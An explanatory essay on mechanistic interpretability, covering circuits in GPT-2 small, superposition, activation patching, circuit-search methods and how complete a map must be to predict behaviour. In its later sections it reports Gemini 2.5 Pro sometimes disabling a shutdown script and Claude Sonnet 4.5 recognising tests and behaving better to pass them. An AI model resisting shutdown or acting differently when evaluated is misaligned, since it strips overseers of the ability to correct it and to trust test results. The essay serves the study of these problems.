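# How much of a large neural network must be mapped before its behaviour can be predicted

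## What a map of a neural network is

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers called weights. Engineers write the arithmetic and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights until the program does its task well on a large body of examples. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research concerned with working out, part by part, what the trained network computes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal.

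A map describes some of a network's internal parts and how they produce its outputs. The remainder is everything in the network that the map leaves out. A map normally leaves some remainder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts incompleteness first among the limits of such work, since an analyst may find one computation that contributes to a behaviour and miss others. How large the remainder can be before it prevents accurate prediction is an open question.

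### From a prompt to an answer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token that could come next. Suppose the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". First, the model replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, then passes these lists through 12 layers. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They change with each prompt, but the weights used to compute them, which the model learned in training, stay the same.

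Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, 144 in all. At each position, a head computes a share for every position up to and including that one, and the shares add up to one. It then adds a mixture of the information at those positions, weighted by the shares, to the current position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that where a head takes information from and what it copies can be separated, because different weight matrices determine each.

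The second part, the MLP (“multilayer perceptron”) layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the activations there by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. Among other things, MLP layers often supply facts that the model learned in training.

Neither part overwrites what came before. Both add their output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream:

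total after a layer = total before it + outputs of its attention heads + output of its MLP layer

The final total is therefore the embedding plus one contribution from every head and every MLP layer, so we can speak of a single component's contribution. But each component computes its contribution from the total at that point, so a change in an early layer can alter everything after it.

At the last position, the network multiplies the final total by one more matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program then picks either the highest-scoring token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and runs the network again, so a fifty-token answer takes fifty runs.

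### The indirect object task

The prompt about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes it. They called the task indirect object identification because the missing word is the indirect object of "gave". One of the two names appears twice, and the correct completion is the name that appears once, "Mary".

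Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. They used both orders of the names in the opening clause. Every inserted word was one token long, so that each position held the same kind of word in all prompts from a template.

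The natural way to compare two answers is by the margin, which is the model's score for one answer minus its score for the strongest alternative, here "Mary" minus "John". Because of the softmax, a margin of m makes the first name e to the power m times as probable as the second. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found an average margin of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. But the right name's probability averaged only 49%. Most of the rest went to tokens that were neither name, which the margin leaves out. Someone who can forecast the margin perfectly therefore knows which of the two names scores higher, but can't yet predict what GPT-2 small will write.

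A simple rule is enough to do the task. Find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. A map has to locate the steps in particular parts of the network, so the rule alone is not a map, even if GPT-2 small follows it. The model could also reach the same answers another way. Wang and colleagues proposed a set of 26 attention heads for this task.

### Why full access to the weights is not enough

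Anyone can download every weight of GPT-2 small, repeat any run exactly and record each activation along the way, but these numbers come without an interpretation. Elhage and colleagues compare interpreting them to turning a compiled program, a file of machine instructions, back into readable source code. If anything, interpreting a network is harder, because somebody once wrote the compiled program's source code, whereas a network's developers design only the training procedure and no readable version of the result ever existed.

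Interpreting a network one number at a time does not work either. As the same paper explains, one could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream, rotate all the matrices that interact with it to match, and get a network with different weights and activations that behaves identically on every prompt. So a single entry in the residual stream has no meaning of its own, and any meaning there is belongs to patterns across many entries.

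Having access to all of a network's weights does not guarantee understanding how it works. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind of sum one does on a clock face. Where a person would add and carry, the network used Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers had all of its weights from the start but understood its method only in retrospect.

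Running the network shows its output for one prompt, but not what it will do on the next.

### What maps are made of

Researchers map neural networks using three kinds of unit. The most obvious is the component, an attention head or an MLP layer, because the architecture already defines it. A map of components is usually a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of one behaviour. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) notes that "circuit" first referred to connections between features and that later work extended the term to components. Components may not be the natural units of the computation, however. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that a single head can take part in several unrelated tasks and that some representations span multiple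 layers.

Features are the second unit. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that stands for one recognisable property. For the token "dog", to use an example from Rai and colleagues, a model might register "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". On this picture the activations at a given point are approximately a sum,

activations ≈ (strength of feature 1 × its direction) + (strength of feature 2 × its direction) + …

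and one measures a feature's strength by how far the activations extend along its direction. Barez and colleagues ask two things of a feature: its strength must predict whether the property is present, and changing the strength must change the network's behaviour accordingly. They also report counterexamples to the idea that every property corresponds to a single straight direction, so the sum is a useful approximation for some of what a network represents, perhaps for much of it.

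The third unit is the weights themselves. Sharkey and colleagues argue that a catalogue of features does not by itself describe a network's mechanisms, because the mechanisms lie in the weights and activations are only what they act on. Researchers have therefore tried to split weight matrices into pieces that each do one job. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this approach as one of four families of methods.

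### Why single neurons are poor units

Neurons are plentiful and come with the architecture, which makes them seem a more obvious choice than any of these, but a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

The smallest instructive case has two neurons and three features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses three colours as the illustration; call them red, green and blue. The activations of two neurons are a point in a plane, and a plane has room for only two directions at right angles. Three directions can still spread out evenly, at 120 degrees to one another. To read a colour back, one measures how far the point lies along that colour's direction and replaces any negative result by zero.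 With every colour at strength 1, the arithmetic comes out as follows:

| Colours present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Red, green and blue as read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Shi and colleagues show that this arrangement recovers a colour perfectly when it appears alone. When two colours appear together, each is recovered at half strength. All three together cancel out, so no method can distinguish the result from an empty input. The scheme is useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Neither neuron can be interpreted alone, because a value of −0.5 on neuron 1 fits green and blue equally well.

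Networks do learn such arrangements. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress lists of artificial features into fewer numbers and then restore them. With five features and two dimensions, a network that often saw many features at once kept only the two most important. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually absent, the network stored more of them than it had dimensions, sometimes arranging them in triangles, but the stored features interfered with one another somewhat. The researchers warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

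Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, because neurons can respond to several features for other reasons. Shi and colleagues give a simple example in which two features are stored at right angles and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, so that each neuron responds to both features although the features do not overlap. In either case, a map that used single neurons as its units would be wrong. Superposition is the harder problem because overlapping features also affect the weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study the resulting stray connections and regard them as a central obstacle to moving from explaining one output to reasoning about the whole model.

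### Two experiments

A proposed map, whatever its units, is a claim about causes, and researchers test it by interfering with the network while it runs. In ablation, one such test, they replace a component's activation with zero, an average, or its value on another prompt to see what depends on it. If the margin between "Mary" and "John" collapses, the component mattered to that prediction.

The choice of replacement determines what the experiment removes. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's usual level of activity. They instead used averages over sentences with three different names, which kept the grammar and the presence of names but erased the repetition of a name. Averages over the task's own prompts would have preserved that repetition, which the network needs for the task, because a name occurs twice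 in every prompt.

Ablation shows that something depends on a component but reveals little about what the component contributes. To find that out, researchers use an interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching. They run the network on one prompt, copy an internal activation, and insert it into a run on another prompt. If the activation carries a certain piece of information, the second run should continue as though that information had come from its own prompt.

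Wang and colleagues did this with the outputs of four attention heads that they suspected of passing on which name was the repeated one. That information could take two forms, the name itself or the place where it first stood, and they built source prompts that changed one or both. In terms of the Mary and John sentence, with the margin always "Mary" minus "John":

| Source prompt for the four heads | What differs from the original | Average margin |
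|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | nothing | 3.55 |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | the repeated name | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | its place | −0.99 |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | both | −3.16 |

In the last row, the network still receives the original prompt but scores "John" above "Mary" by nearly as much as it had originally favoured "Mary". The four heads evidently carry both place and name information, and place has the larger effect. The two effects are also nearly additive. Wang and colleagues approximated the margin as 2.31 × place + 0.99 × name, where each term is 1 for the original value and −1 for the reversed one, with an average error of 7% of the original margin. They could not fully determine what the place signal consists of.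 When they took the heads' outputs from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name, the margin stayed at 3.57, so the signal seems to depend on that distance rather than on absolute position in the text.

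## Stating what has to be predicted

The formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to their four heads predicts an average margin over many prompts, for a handful of alterations to GPT-2 small. This predicts the network's behaviour only in a modest sense. The formula does not predict which name scores higher on a given prompt, what the network does with sentences unlike the templates, or whether the network ever writes something outrageous. A map can be good enough for one of these predictions and useless for another, so researchers have to say what they want to predict before they can say how much of the network they need to map.

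### Seven things to predict

| Prediction | Example with GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| An average score on a task | The average margin between the two names over 1,000 prompts |
| The exact answer to each prompt | Which name scores higher on this prompt |
| The model's mistakes | Which prompts make it prefer the repeated name |
| Answers to a new kind of prompt | Which name wins when a whole paragraph comes first |
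| The effect of altering the network | The margin after an engineer deletes one head |
| The rate of a rare failure | How many prompts in ten million lead it to print a real phone number |
| That something never happens | No prompt leads it to print one |

The order runs roughly from easy to hard, with exceptions. For example, it is easy to predict that GPT-2 small will fail the task if an engineer deletes all 144 of its attention heads.

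Each prediction also needs a list of possible answers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) fixes a set of candidates for every prompt, takes the highest-scoring candidate as the model's choice, and counts an error whenever that choice differs from the correct answer. The candidates are the two names in the indirect object task, and 14 argument names in a task where a small model completes the documentation of a Python function. Predicting the next token from the full vocabulary is much harder, since GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens, and predicting a passage is harder still. Someone who gets each token right 99% of the time, independently, gets an entire fifty-token answer right only about 60% of the time. If the model samples its tokens at random, even a complete map can predict only how probable each text is.

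A model's behaviour on new kinds of prompt is hard to predict because two readings of a component can agree on every prompt that researchers used to build the map. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose masculine Spanish words. In their toy data, every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor, so the neuron could stand for "doctor" or "male" and the predicted translations would be the same. The predictions would differ for a sentence about a female doctor. Lee and colleagues want interpretability to produce claims that this kind of test could show to be false, and ultimately to tell developers which inputs will cause problems before they occur.

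A map may fail to predict rare failures because of what it omits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a minimal explanation may leave out variables that matter only on rare inputs. Omitting these variables hardly changes an average, but they could be the entire cause of a failure that occurs once in a million prompts. A claim that something never happens must hold for every prompt, and GPT-2 small's vocabulary allows about 10^94 prompts of just 20 tokens.

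### From a partial map to a predicted answer

Suppose that a map accounts for part of each answer's score and the remainder supplies the rest. Subtracting the runner-up's score from the favourite's gives

full margin = mapped margin + remainder's effect on the gap

The map's favourite is certain to win only if the remainder's largest possible effect on the gap is smaller than the mapped margin. Whatever the remainder adds to both scores alike cancels out. But if each score may be off by up to 0.75 in either direction, the gap may be off by 1.5, because one score could be too high while the other is too low. Here is what that means for a wide and a narrow margin:

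| Mapped margin | Remainder's possible effect | Full margin lies between | Is the winner certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | up to 1.5 either way | 2.5 and 5.5 | yes |
| 0.5 | up to 1.5 either way | −1.0 and 2.0 | no |

With more than two candidates, the favourite has to pass this test against each of its rivals.

The percentage of the margin that a map recovers is a poor guide to whether it predicts the right winner. If the full margin is 5.5 and the map gives 4.0, the map misses more than a quarter of the margin but still predicts the right winner. If the full margin is −0.1 and the map gives 0.5, an omission of 0.6 is enough to make the prediction wrong.

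Researchers seldom have a firm limit on the effect of the unmapped remainder, so they may have to settle for probabilities. Suppose its effect on the gap varies across prompts according to a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5. The map's prediction is then wrong about 0.4% of the time when the mapped margin is 4.0, and 37% of the time when it is 0.5. If the effects are independent, they largely cancel over many prompts, and the average margin over 100 of them would typically be off by only 0.15. This is why averages are the easiest thing to predict. A claim that the network never does something still needs the firm limit, because a single counterexample refutes it even if the effects cancel on average.

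In a real network, the remainder's effect is also harder to determine than in this arithmetic, because the remainder feeds into the mapped heads and can change their part of the score as well as its own. Ablation does not measure the combined effect reliably, because other components sometimes compensate for the ablated one.

### What an average conceals

If a model's margin is +4 on nine prompts and −1 on a tenth, where it makes a mistake, its average margin is (9 × 4 − 1) ÷ 10 = 3.5. A "map" that returns 3.5 for every prompt matches that average exactly and predicts the model's answer correctly on nine of the ten prompts, but fails to predict the one mistake.

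The usual score for a circuit has the same weakness. Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit, run with the rest of the network ablated, matches the full model, and Zhang and colleagues compute it from average margins:

faithfulness = (circuit's average − average with everything ablated) ÷ (full model's average − average with everything ablated)

The map that always returns 3.5 scores a perfect 1 on this formula. Real circuits can come close to this. The 26-head circuit for the indirect object task scores 0.956, but Zhang and colleagues found that it reproduced only 15.2% of GPT-2 small's mistakes.

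Researchers often ask how much of a model's loss a map recovers, where the loss is the average penalty, over ordinary text, for giving a low probability to the token that comes next. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between interpretability researchers, one participant points out that on this scale GPT-2 small is already most of the way to GPT-4. The participant estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5, but said the numbers needed checking. A map that recovered 90% might then describe only abilities that worried nobody. The reply was that much of the difference that matters for safety comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from GPT-4 being 1% better everywhere. If so, researchers would have to test a map in those places, because a map with a high overall percentage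 could miss all of them.

### What a map has to beat

Anyone who already has the prompt can run the model instead of using a map. This takes one run per token and gives the exact scores, so a map can't be more accurate and has to offer something else, such as less computation or an answer that covers many prompts at once. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that running a complex agent in its exact environment is generally the most efficient way to predict it.

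Always predicting the correct answer takes even less effort, since it requires an answer key but no access to the model. On a test set of 26,000 indirect object prompts, Zhang and colleagues counted 225 errors by GPT-2 small, so always predicting the correct name would have matched the model 99.1% of the time. A map that agrees with the model on 99% of those prompts therefore does slightly worse than a rule that uses no interpretability. However, the rule never predicts a mistake, so a map can do better on the prompts the model gets wrong.

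One can forecast a model's mistakes without an answer key by running it once and flagging the prompts with the smallest gap in confidence between its top two answers. Zhang and colleagues note that errors may be concentrated where this gap is small, which would make the flag informative. Knowing that the model is wrong is enough to identify its answer when there are only two candidates, but not when there are 14, so in that case a map that predicted the exact wrong answer would add information.

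For predicting rates, the alternative to mapping the network is sampling, which means running the model on many randomly drawn prompts and counting. Ten thousand runs measure a 1% failure rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Rarer failures require more runs, and a million runs still have a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in a million runs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, uses random sampling as its standard. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) tests whether an estimate deduced from a model's weights has an average squared error as low as that of sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC calls sampling "a challenging baseline", even for models with a few hundred weights.

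Finally, a model's outward behaviour may be enough to predict what it will do, without a map of its internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

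*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* proposes comparing all such methods by the accuracy of their forecasts, in four settings of increasing difficulty. Its pilot used Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small language model from Google. A simple classifier that read the network's activations did no better than chance on data unlike its own training data, with a squared forecasting error of 0.501, while forecasts from outward behaviour had an error of 0.104. This is one small pilot on an author's own web page, so it is weak evidence about maps in general, but few papers report the comparison.

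### When running the model is no substitute

A developer who is about to release a model cannot test it on the prompts that users will write next year, and tests on this year's prompts are informative only if next year's are similar. A map could help if it described a mechanism that carries over to the new prompts, but the translation neuron shows that a mapped mechanism does not always carry over.

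Sampling also cannot rule out rare failures. If a million runs show no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million, the upper limit at 95% confidence. A model with that rate would fail about 3,000 times in a billion prompts. More runs would lower the limit.

Tests can also mislead because a model may behave differently when it is tested. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers at Anthropic then subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the activations associated here with being evaluated, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents this as a success for working with model internals, but warns that it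 is hard to tell whether an intervention has removed awareness of the test or merely had side effects. The 8% is therefore less certain than a figure from an ordinary test, but the 0% was clearly misleading.

### How complete does the map have to be?

Interpretability researchers disagree about how large a remainder they can accept. Part of the disagreement arises because they want to predict different things.

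People who want to rule out dangerous behaviour set the most demanding target for prediction. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes of misaligned behaviour that "we cannot meaningfully predict such behaviors, and therefore struggle to rule them out" without understanding models' internal mechanisms. He argues that outward behaviour is poor evidence about deceit because the model may be deceiving the observer, and he compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists. His goal is a kind of brain scan that would probably find most of a model's serious problems. But he calls progress "not an all-or-nothing matter", since every advance makes some problems easier to diagnose.

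The sceptical participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* required "many nines of reliability". Another participant replied that explaining an important part of a computation, or just the gist, might be enough to be useful, and that 99% was probably unachievable because models seem to be large stacks of heuristics that interact in messy ways. But this second participant also expected that one particular plan, listing all of a model's features to show that none is deceptive, would need something like 99.9%, so the two nearly agreed about claims that something never happens.

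Google DeepMind's team has largely given up on the complete account. Their post lists the obstacles: superposition, self-repair (the network compensates for ablated parts, which makes ablation hard to interpret), the extra complexity of agents that use tools over many steps, and learned features that still fail to reconstruct a significant part of the activations. The team spent much of 2024 trying to reduce that reconstruction error, but came to doubt that they knew how much a reduction mattered. They ask "What error do we need" and how to translate that error into knowledge of what the method can do. They now prefer to start from a concrete task, try the simplest method first, and measure success on the task. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give robust guarantees.

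The team's main example is the steering vector for Sonnet 4.5, which came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. They write that "partial understanding sufficed", and it did suffice for changing the model's behaviour. But nobody had forecast the 8% figure, which the researchers learned by running the altered model. The case is therefore good evidence that a little knowledge can make a useful tool, and weaker evidence that it lets anyone predict what a model will do. The post does treat prediction as a fair test of understanding, since one of its suggested tasks is to find a minimal change to a prompt that changes the model's behaviour predictably.

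Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) with two reasons for still aiming at full understanding. It can distinguish between hypotheses that outward behaviour alone can't, such as whether or not a model is scheming, much as a debugger quickly exposes mistaken assumptions about a program. It is also more likely to carry over to future systems, because someone who knows why a safety method works can better judge when it will fail. Gao concedes that "the strongest metrics we can come up with give a score of precisely zero" for every existing technique, and sees this as a reason to improve scores on weaker metrics step by step. He points to small models that his team trained to be easy to interpret, in which half a dozen neurons and attention channels explain a behaviour about as complex as the indirect object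 task. He acknowledges that these models aren't quite comparable with ones that weren't trained to be interpretable.

A commenter on Gao's essay raised what seems to me the hardest problem for anyone who wants certainty from a partial map.

 

The commenter objected that studying only the relevant parts of a model is not enough to answer a specific question about it with certainty, because one also has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. In terms of the margin rule, even a perfect account of the mapped part has to be combined with a limit on the remainder. The commenter doubted that people could ever obtain such a limit for a large model, since "reality is very detailed" and AI systems inherit much of that detail.

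ARC published *AlgZoo* with this debate in mind and defined "full understanding" numerically. ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of the model's performance deduced from its structure. It scores the explanation by adding up, in bits, the coincidences the explanation has to assume and how surprising the true performance still is given the estimate. Understanding is full when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. In practice, ARC concentrates on the easier goal of doing as well as sampling, and notes that partial success could already help estimate the probability of rare events. ARC also does not require the result to be readable by a person, which avoids part of the commenter's objection.

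Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject mechanistic interpretability altogether in their AI Frontiers article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and that a model whose weights fill terabytes is unlikely to have an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Keeping only a model's main features would compress it but lose the unusual cases, and they write that "Edge cases, and how a system responds to them, are often where risks arise." They also describe the returns on years of research as "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes this kind of judgment with examples in which interpretability led to better models, including an image classifier from 2013. Those examples are engineering improvements and don't show that anyone can predict a model's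 unusual behaviour.

The argument about edge cases is strong against short explanations, but it also applies to Hendrycks and Hiscott's own proposal. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, which is a coarser description than a circuit and also leaves out detail. One has to test whether a coarse description loses the edge cases.

There is still a general case for coarse descriptions, which Evan Hubinger makes in *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models* (2022). He argues that a specific account of how a network works can be literally false and still predict well, whereas "something more complicated is going on" is nearly always true but predicts nothing. He suggests building several independent accounts and trusting the predictions they agree on. A commenter replied that this works when most plausible mechanisms lead to the same behaviour, for example because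 training has already ruled out the alternatives, and fails when the prediction depends on the details of the mechanism. On the indirect object task, most plausible mechanisms lead to the same answer for a prompt with a margin of 4, but the answer probably depends on the details when the margin is 0.1.

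## Mapping attention heads and the connections between them

Most attempts to describe a language model's mechanism in that kind of detail have produced circuits, which researchers find by searching through the network's components and the connections between them.

A search must cover far more connections than components. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers all write to the residual stream, and later components read from it, so each component has a possible connection, or edge, to every later one. Each head reads the stream in three ways. It compares a query from the current position with keys from every position so far to set how much attention each position gets, then copies information from those positions through its values. With these three inputs counted separately, and the embedding and final scores included, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

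### From prompts to a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine that circuit researchers had been following by hand. Researchers first choose a behaviour, prompts that elicit it, and a score such as the margin. They also need counterfactual prompts, which resemble the originals but lack whatever the behaviour responds to. For example, given the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small gives more probability to two-digit endings above 17. In the counterfactual version the war starts in 1501, so almost any ending is possible.

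Researchers next choose the unit to test, which might be a whole head or a single edge. They replace one unit's activation with its value on a counterfactual prompt and discard the unit if the score changes by less than some threshold. They repeat this until no remaining unit can be discarded.

The counterfactual prompts determine what the circuit explains. Both war sentences call for a year, so a component that only detects that a year is needed has nearly the same activation on both, and swapping the two activations changes little. The search therefore discards that component, even though the model might not write a number at all without it. A circuit found this way explains why the model answers differently on two sets of prompts, but it doesn't include everything the model needs to produce the answer.

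### Tracing a circuit by hand

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output of GPT-2 small. They replaced one head's output on an ordinary indirect object prompt with the same head's output on a prompt with three different names. They let this change affect the final scores only through paths that bypassed all other heads, so they could measure the head's direct effect. They call this method path patching.

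Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero) raised the margin most. These "name movers" put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name and copy what they attend to. When the researchers fed them a name directly, the same name appeared among their five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Two heads in layers 10 and 11 lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

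They then repeated the procedure one step back to find which heads shape the name movers' queries. These were the four heads in layers 7 and 8 whose place and name signals they had separated by interchange interventions. Another step back, they found heads that detect a repeated name. The final circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. People found and interpreted all of them by inspection, which takes a lot of skilled work for one behaviour of one small model.

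### Three automated searches

Conmy and colleagues automated the removal step in an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC compares the circuit's output with the model's using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

KL divergence = sum over all tokens of (model's probability × ln(model's probability ÷ circuit's probability))

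The algorithm starts at the output and tests each incoming edge in turn. It replaces the edge's activation with its counterfactual value and recalculates the divergence. If the divergence rises by less than the threshold, the algorithm permanently removes the edge; otherwise it keeps it. With a threshold of 0.003, it removes an edge whose removal raises the divergence from 0.050 to 0.051, and keeps one whose removal would raise it to 0.058. Because the threshold applies to each removal separately, it doesn't limit the total increase in divergence from thousands of removals.

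On the war sentences, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But it has to test nearly every edge separately, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of heads. The number of edges it keeps also depends on the threshold. For a small model that completes Python documentation, Zhang and colleagues report 129 edges at a threshold of 0.005 and 52 at 0.02.

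Attribution patching needs much less computation because it estimates the effect of every edge at once. A backward pass, the calculation used to train networks, gives the slope of the score with respect to each activation. Multiplying this slope by the difference between the normal and counterfactual activations estimates the effect of replacing one with the other. The estimate fails where the score is flat. Suppose a score equals an activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. At an activation of 2 the slope is zero, so the method estimates that reducing the activation to 0 has no effect, when the score would actually drop by 1. Averaging the slopes at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 gives 0.5, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives the correct drop. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages slopes in this way. It needs only a few forward and backward passes for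 each batch of prompts, after which researchers rank the edges and keep as many as they want.

Edge Pruning finds a circuit by training. It gives every edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of normal and counterfactual activations, and it keeps the model's own weights fixed. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to reduce the KL divergence plus a penalty for keeping edges, and a final step rounds each number to 0 or 1. Each circuit requires its own training run, and the result depends on the starting values. In Zhang and colleagues' three runs on the indirect object task, Edge Pruning kept 256, 268 and 268 edges.

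Optimisation can also find circuits that do not exist. Conmy and colleagues tested an older method that trains a similar set of numbers over a network's components. When the method used zeros as replacements, it could reduce the divergence even on networks whose trained weights they had reset.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers usually judge a finished circuit first by its faithfulness (F). On the normalised scale, a circuit that does no better than ablating everything scores 0, and one that matches the model's average margin scores 1. A score above 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer more strongly than the model does. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version, which does not subtract the margin left after ablating everything. Their 26-head circuit kept 87% of the model's average margin, falling short of the full 3.56 by 0.46.

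Wang and colleagues also tested a circuit with about half as many heads, leaving out the negative heads among others, and it came within 0.1 of the full margin. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller map is better, but it leaves out a good deal, as they found when they removed all three name movers from the model at once. The margin dropped by only 5%, though they had expected the task to fail, because eight other heads took over the copying. These "backup name movers" normally do something else, or copy more weakly, and have a large direct effect only when the name movers are gone. The researchers suggest that the cause may be dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages spare capacity.

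Backup heads make single ablations misleading, because a small change in the margin can mean either that the ablated component does little or that another component takes over for it. The eight backups make up nearly a third of the 26-head circuit. Someone predicting only the intact model's behaviour might not need to map most of them, but predicting what happens after an engineer deletes a name mover requires all eight.

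The completeness test addresses this. One removes the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and from the model, and compares what is left:

incompleteness = |margin of the circuit without K − margin of the model without K|

In a complete circuit, the difference is small for every possible K. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only test a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. They also ran a greedy search, which built up K one part at a time to make the difference as large as possible. It found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The 26-head circuit is an improvement on the smaller one, which failed even on random subsets, but it still fails the greedy search, the hardest version of the test.

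A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary. Removing a single head may not lower the margin, because backup heads can compensate. The test therefore counts a head as necessary if removing it has an effect once some set of other heads has been removed. Every head in the circuit passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original margin.

### Parts that work together or stand in for each other

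Backups are one case of a more general difficulty, which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe with logic gates. Suppose that two components feed a third. In an AND arrangement the third needs both inputs, in an OR arrangement either is enough, and in an ADDER their effects add up. Let each input be 1 on a normal prompt and 0 on a counterfactual one. The output is then:

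| Arrangement | Both inputs normal | One replaced | Both counterfactual | One restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Most searches use noising, which starts from a normal run and inserts counterfactual activations. It reveals the inputs to AND and ADDER gates but misses inputs to OR gates, because replacing only one of them changes nothing. Denoising starts from the counterfactual run and restores normal activations. It reveals OR and ADDER inputs but misses AND inputs, because an AND gate needs both.

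The result of a noising search on an OR arrangement depends on the algorithm. ACDC removes the first input it tests, because this has no effect while the other input remains. It then keeps the other input, which is now the only support, so the order of testing decides which half of the arrangement it finds. Edge Pruning also tends to keep one input, depending on its starting values. Plain attribution patching scores each input separately and finds neither. EAP-IG should do somewhat better, because both inputs weaken together as it moves between the two runs, but Chen and colleagues tested only the plain version.

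To fix this, they run both a noising search and a denoising search. Edges that only noising finds count as AND, edges that only denoising finds count as OR, and edges that both find count as ADDER. In GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, the OR edges almost always came from components with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while the AND edges usually came from components with different functions. If one search keeps many more edges than the other, some ADDER edges end up in the wrong group.

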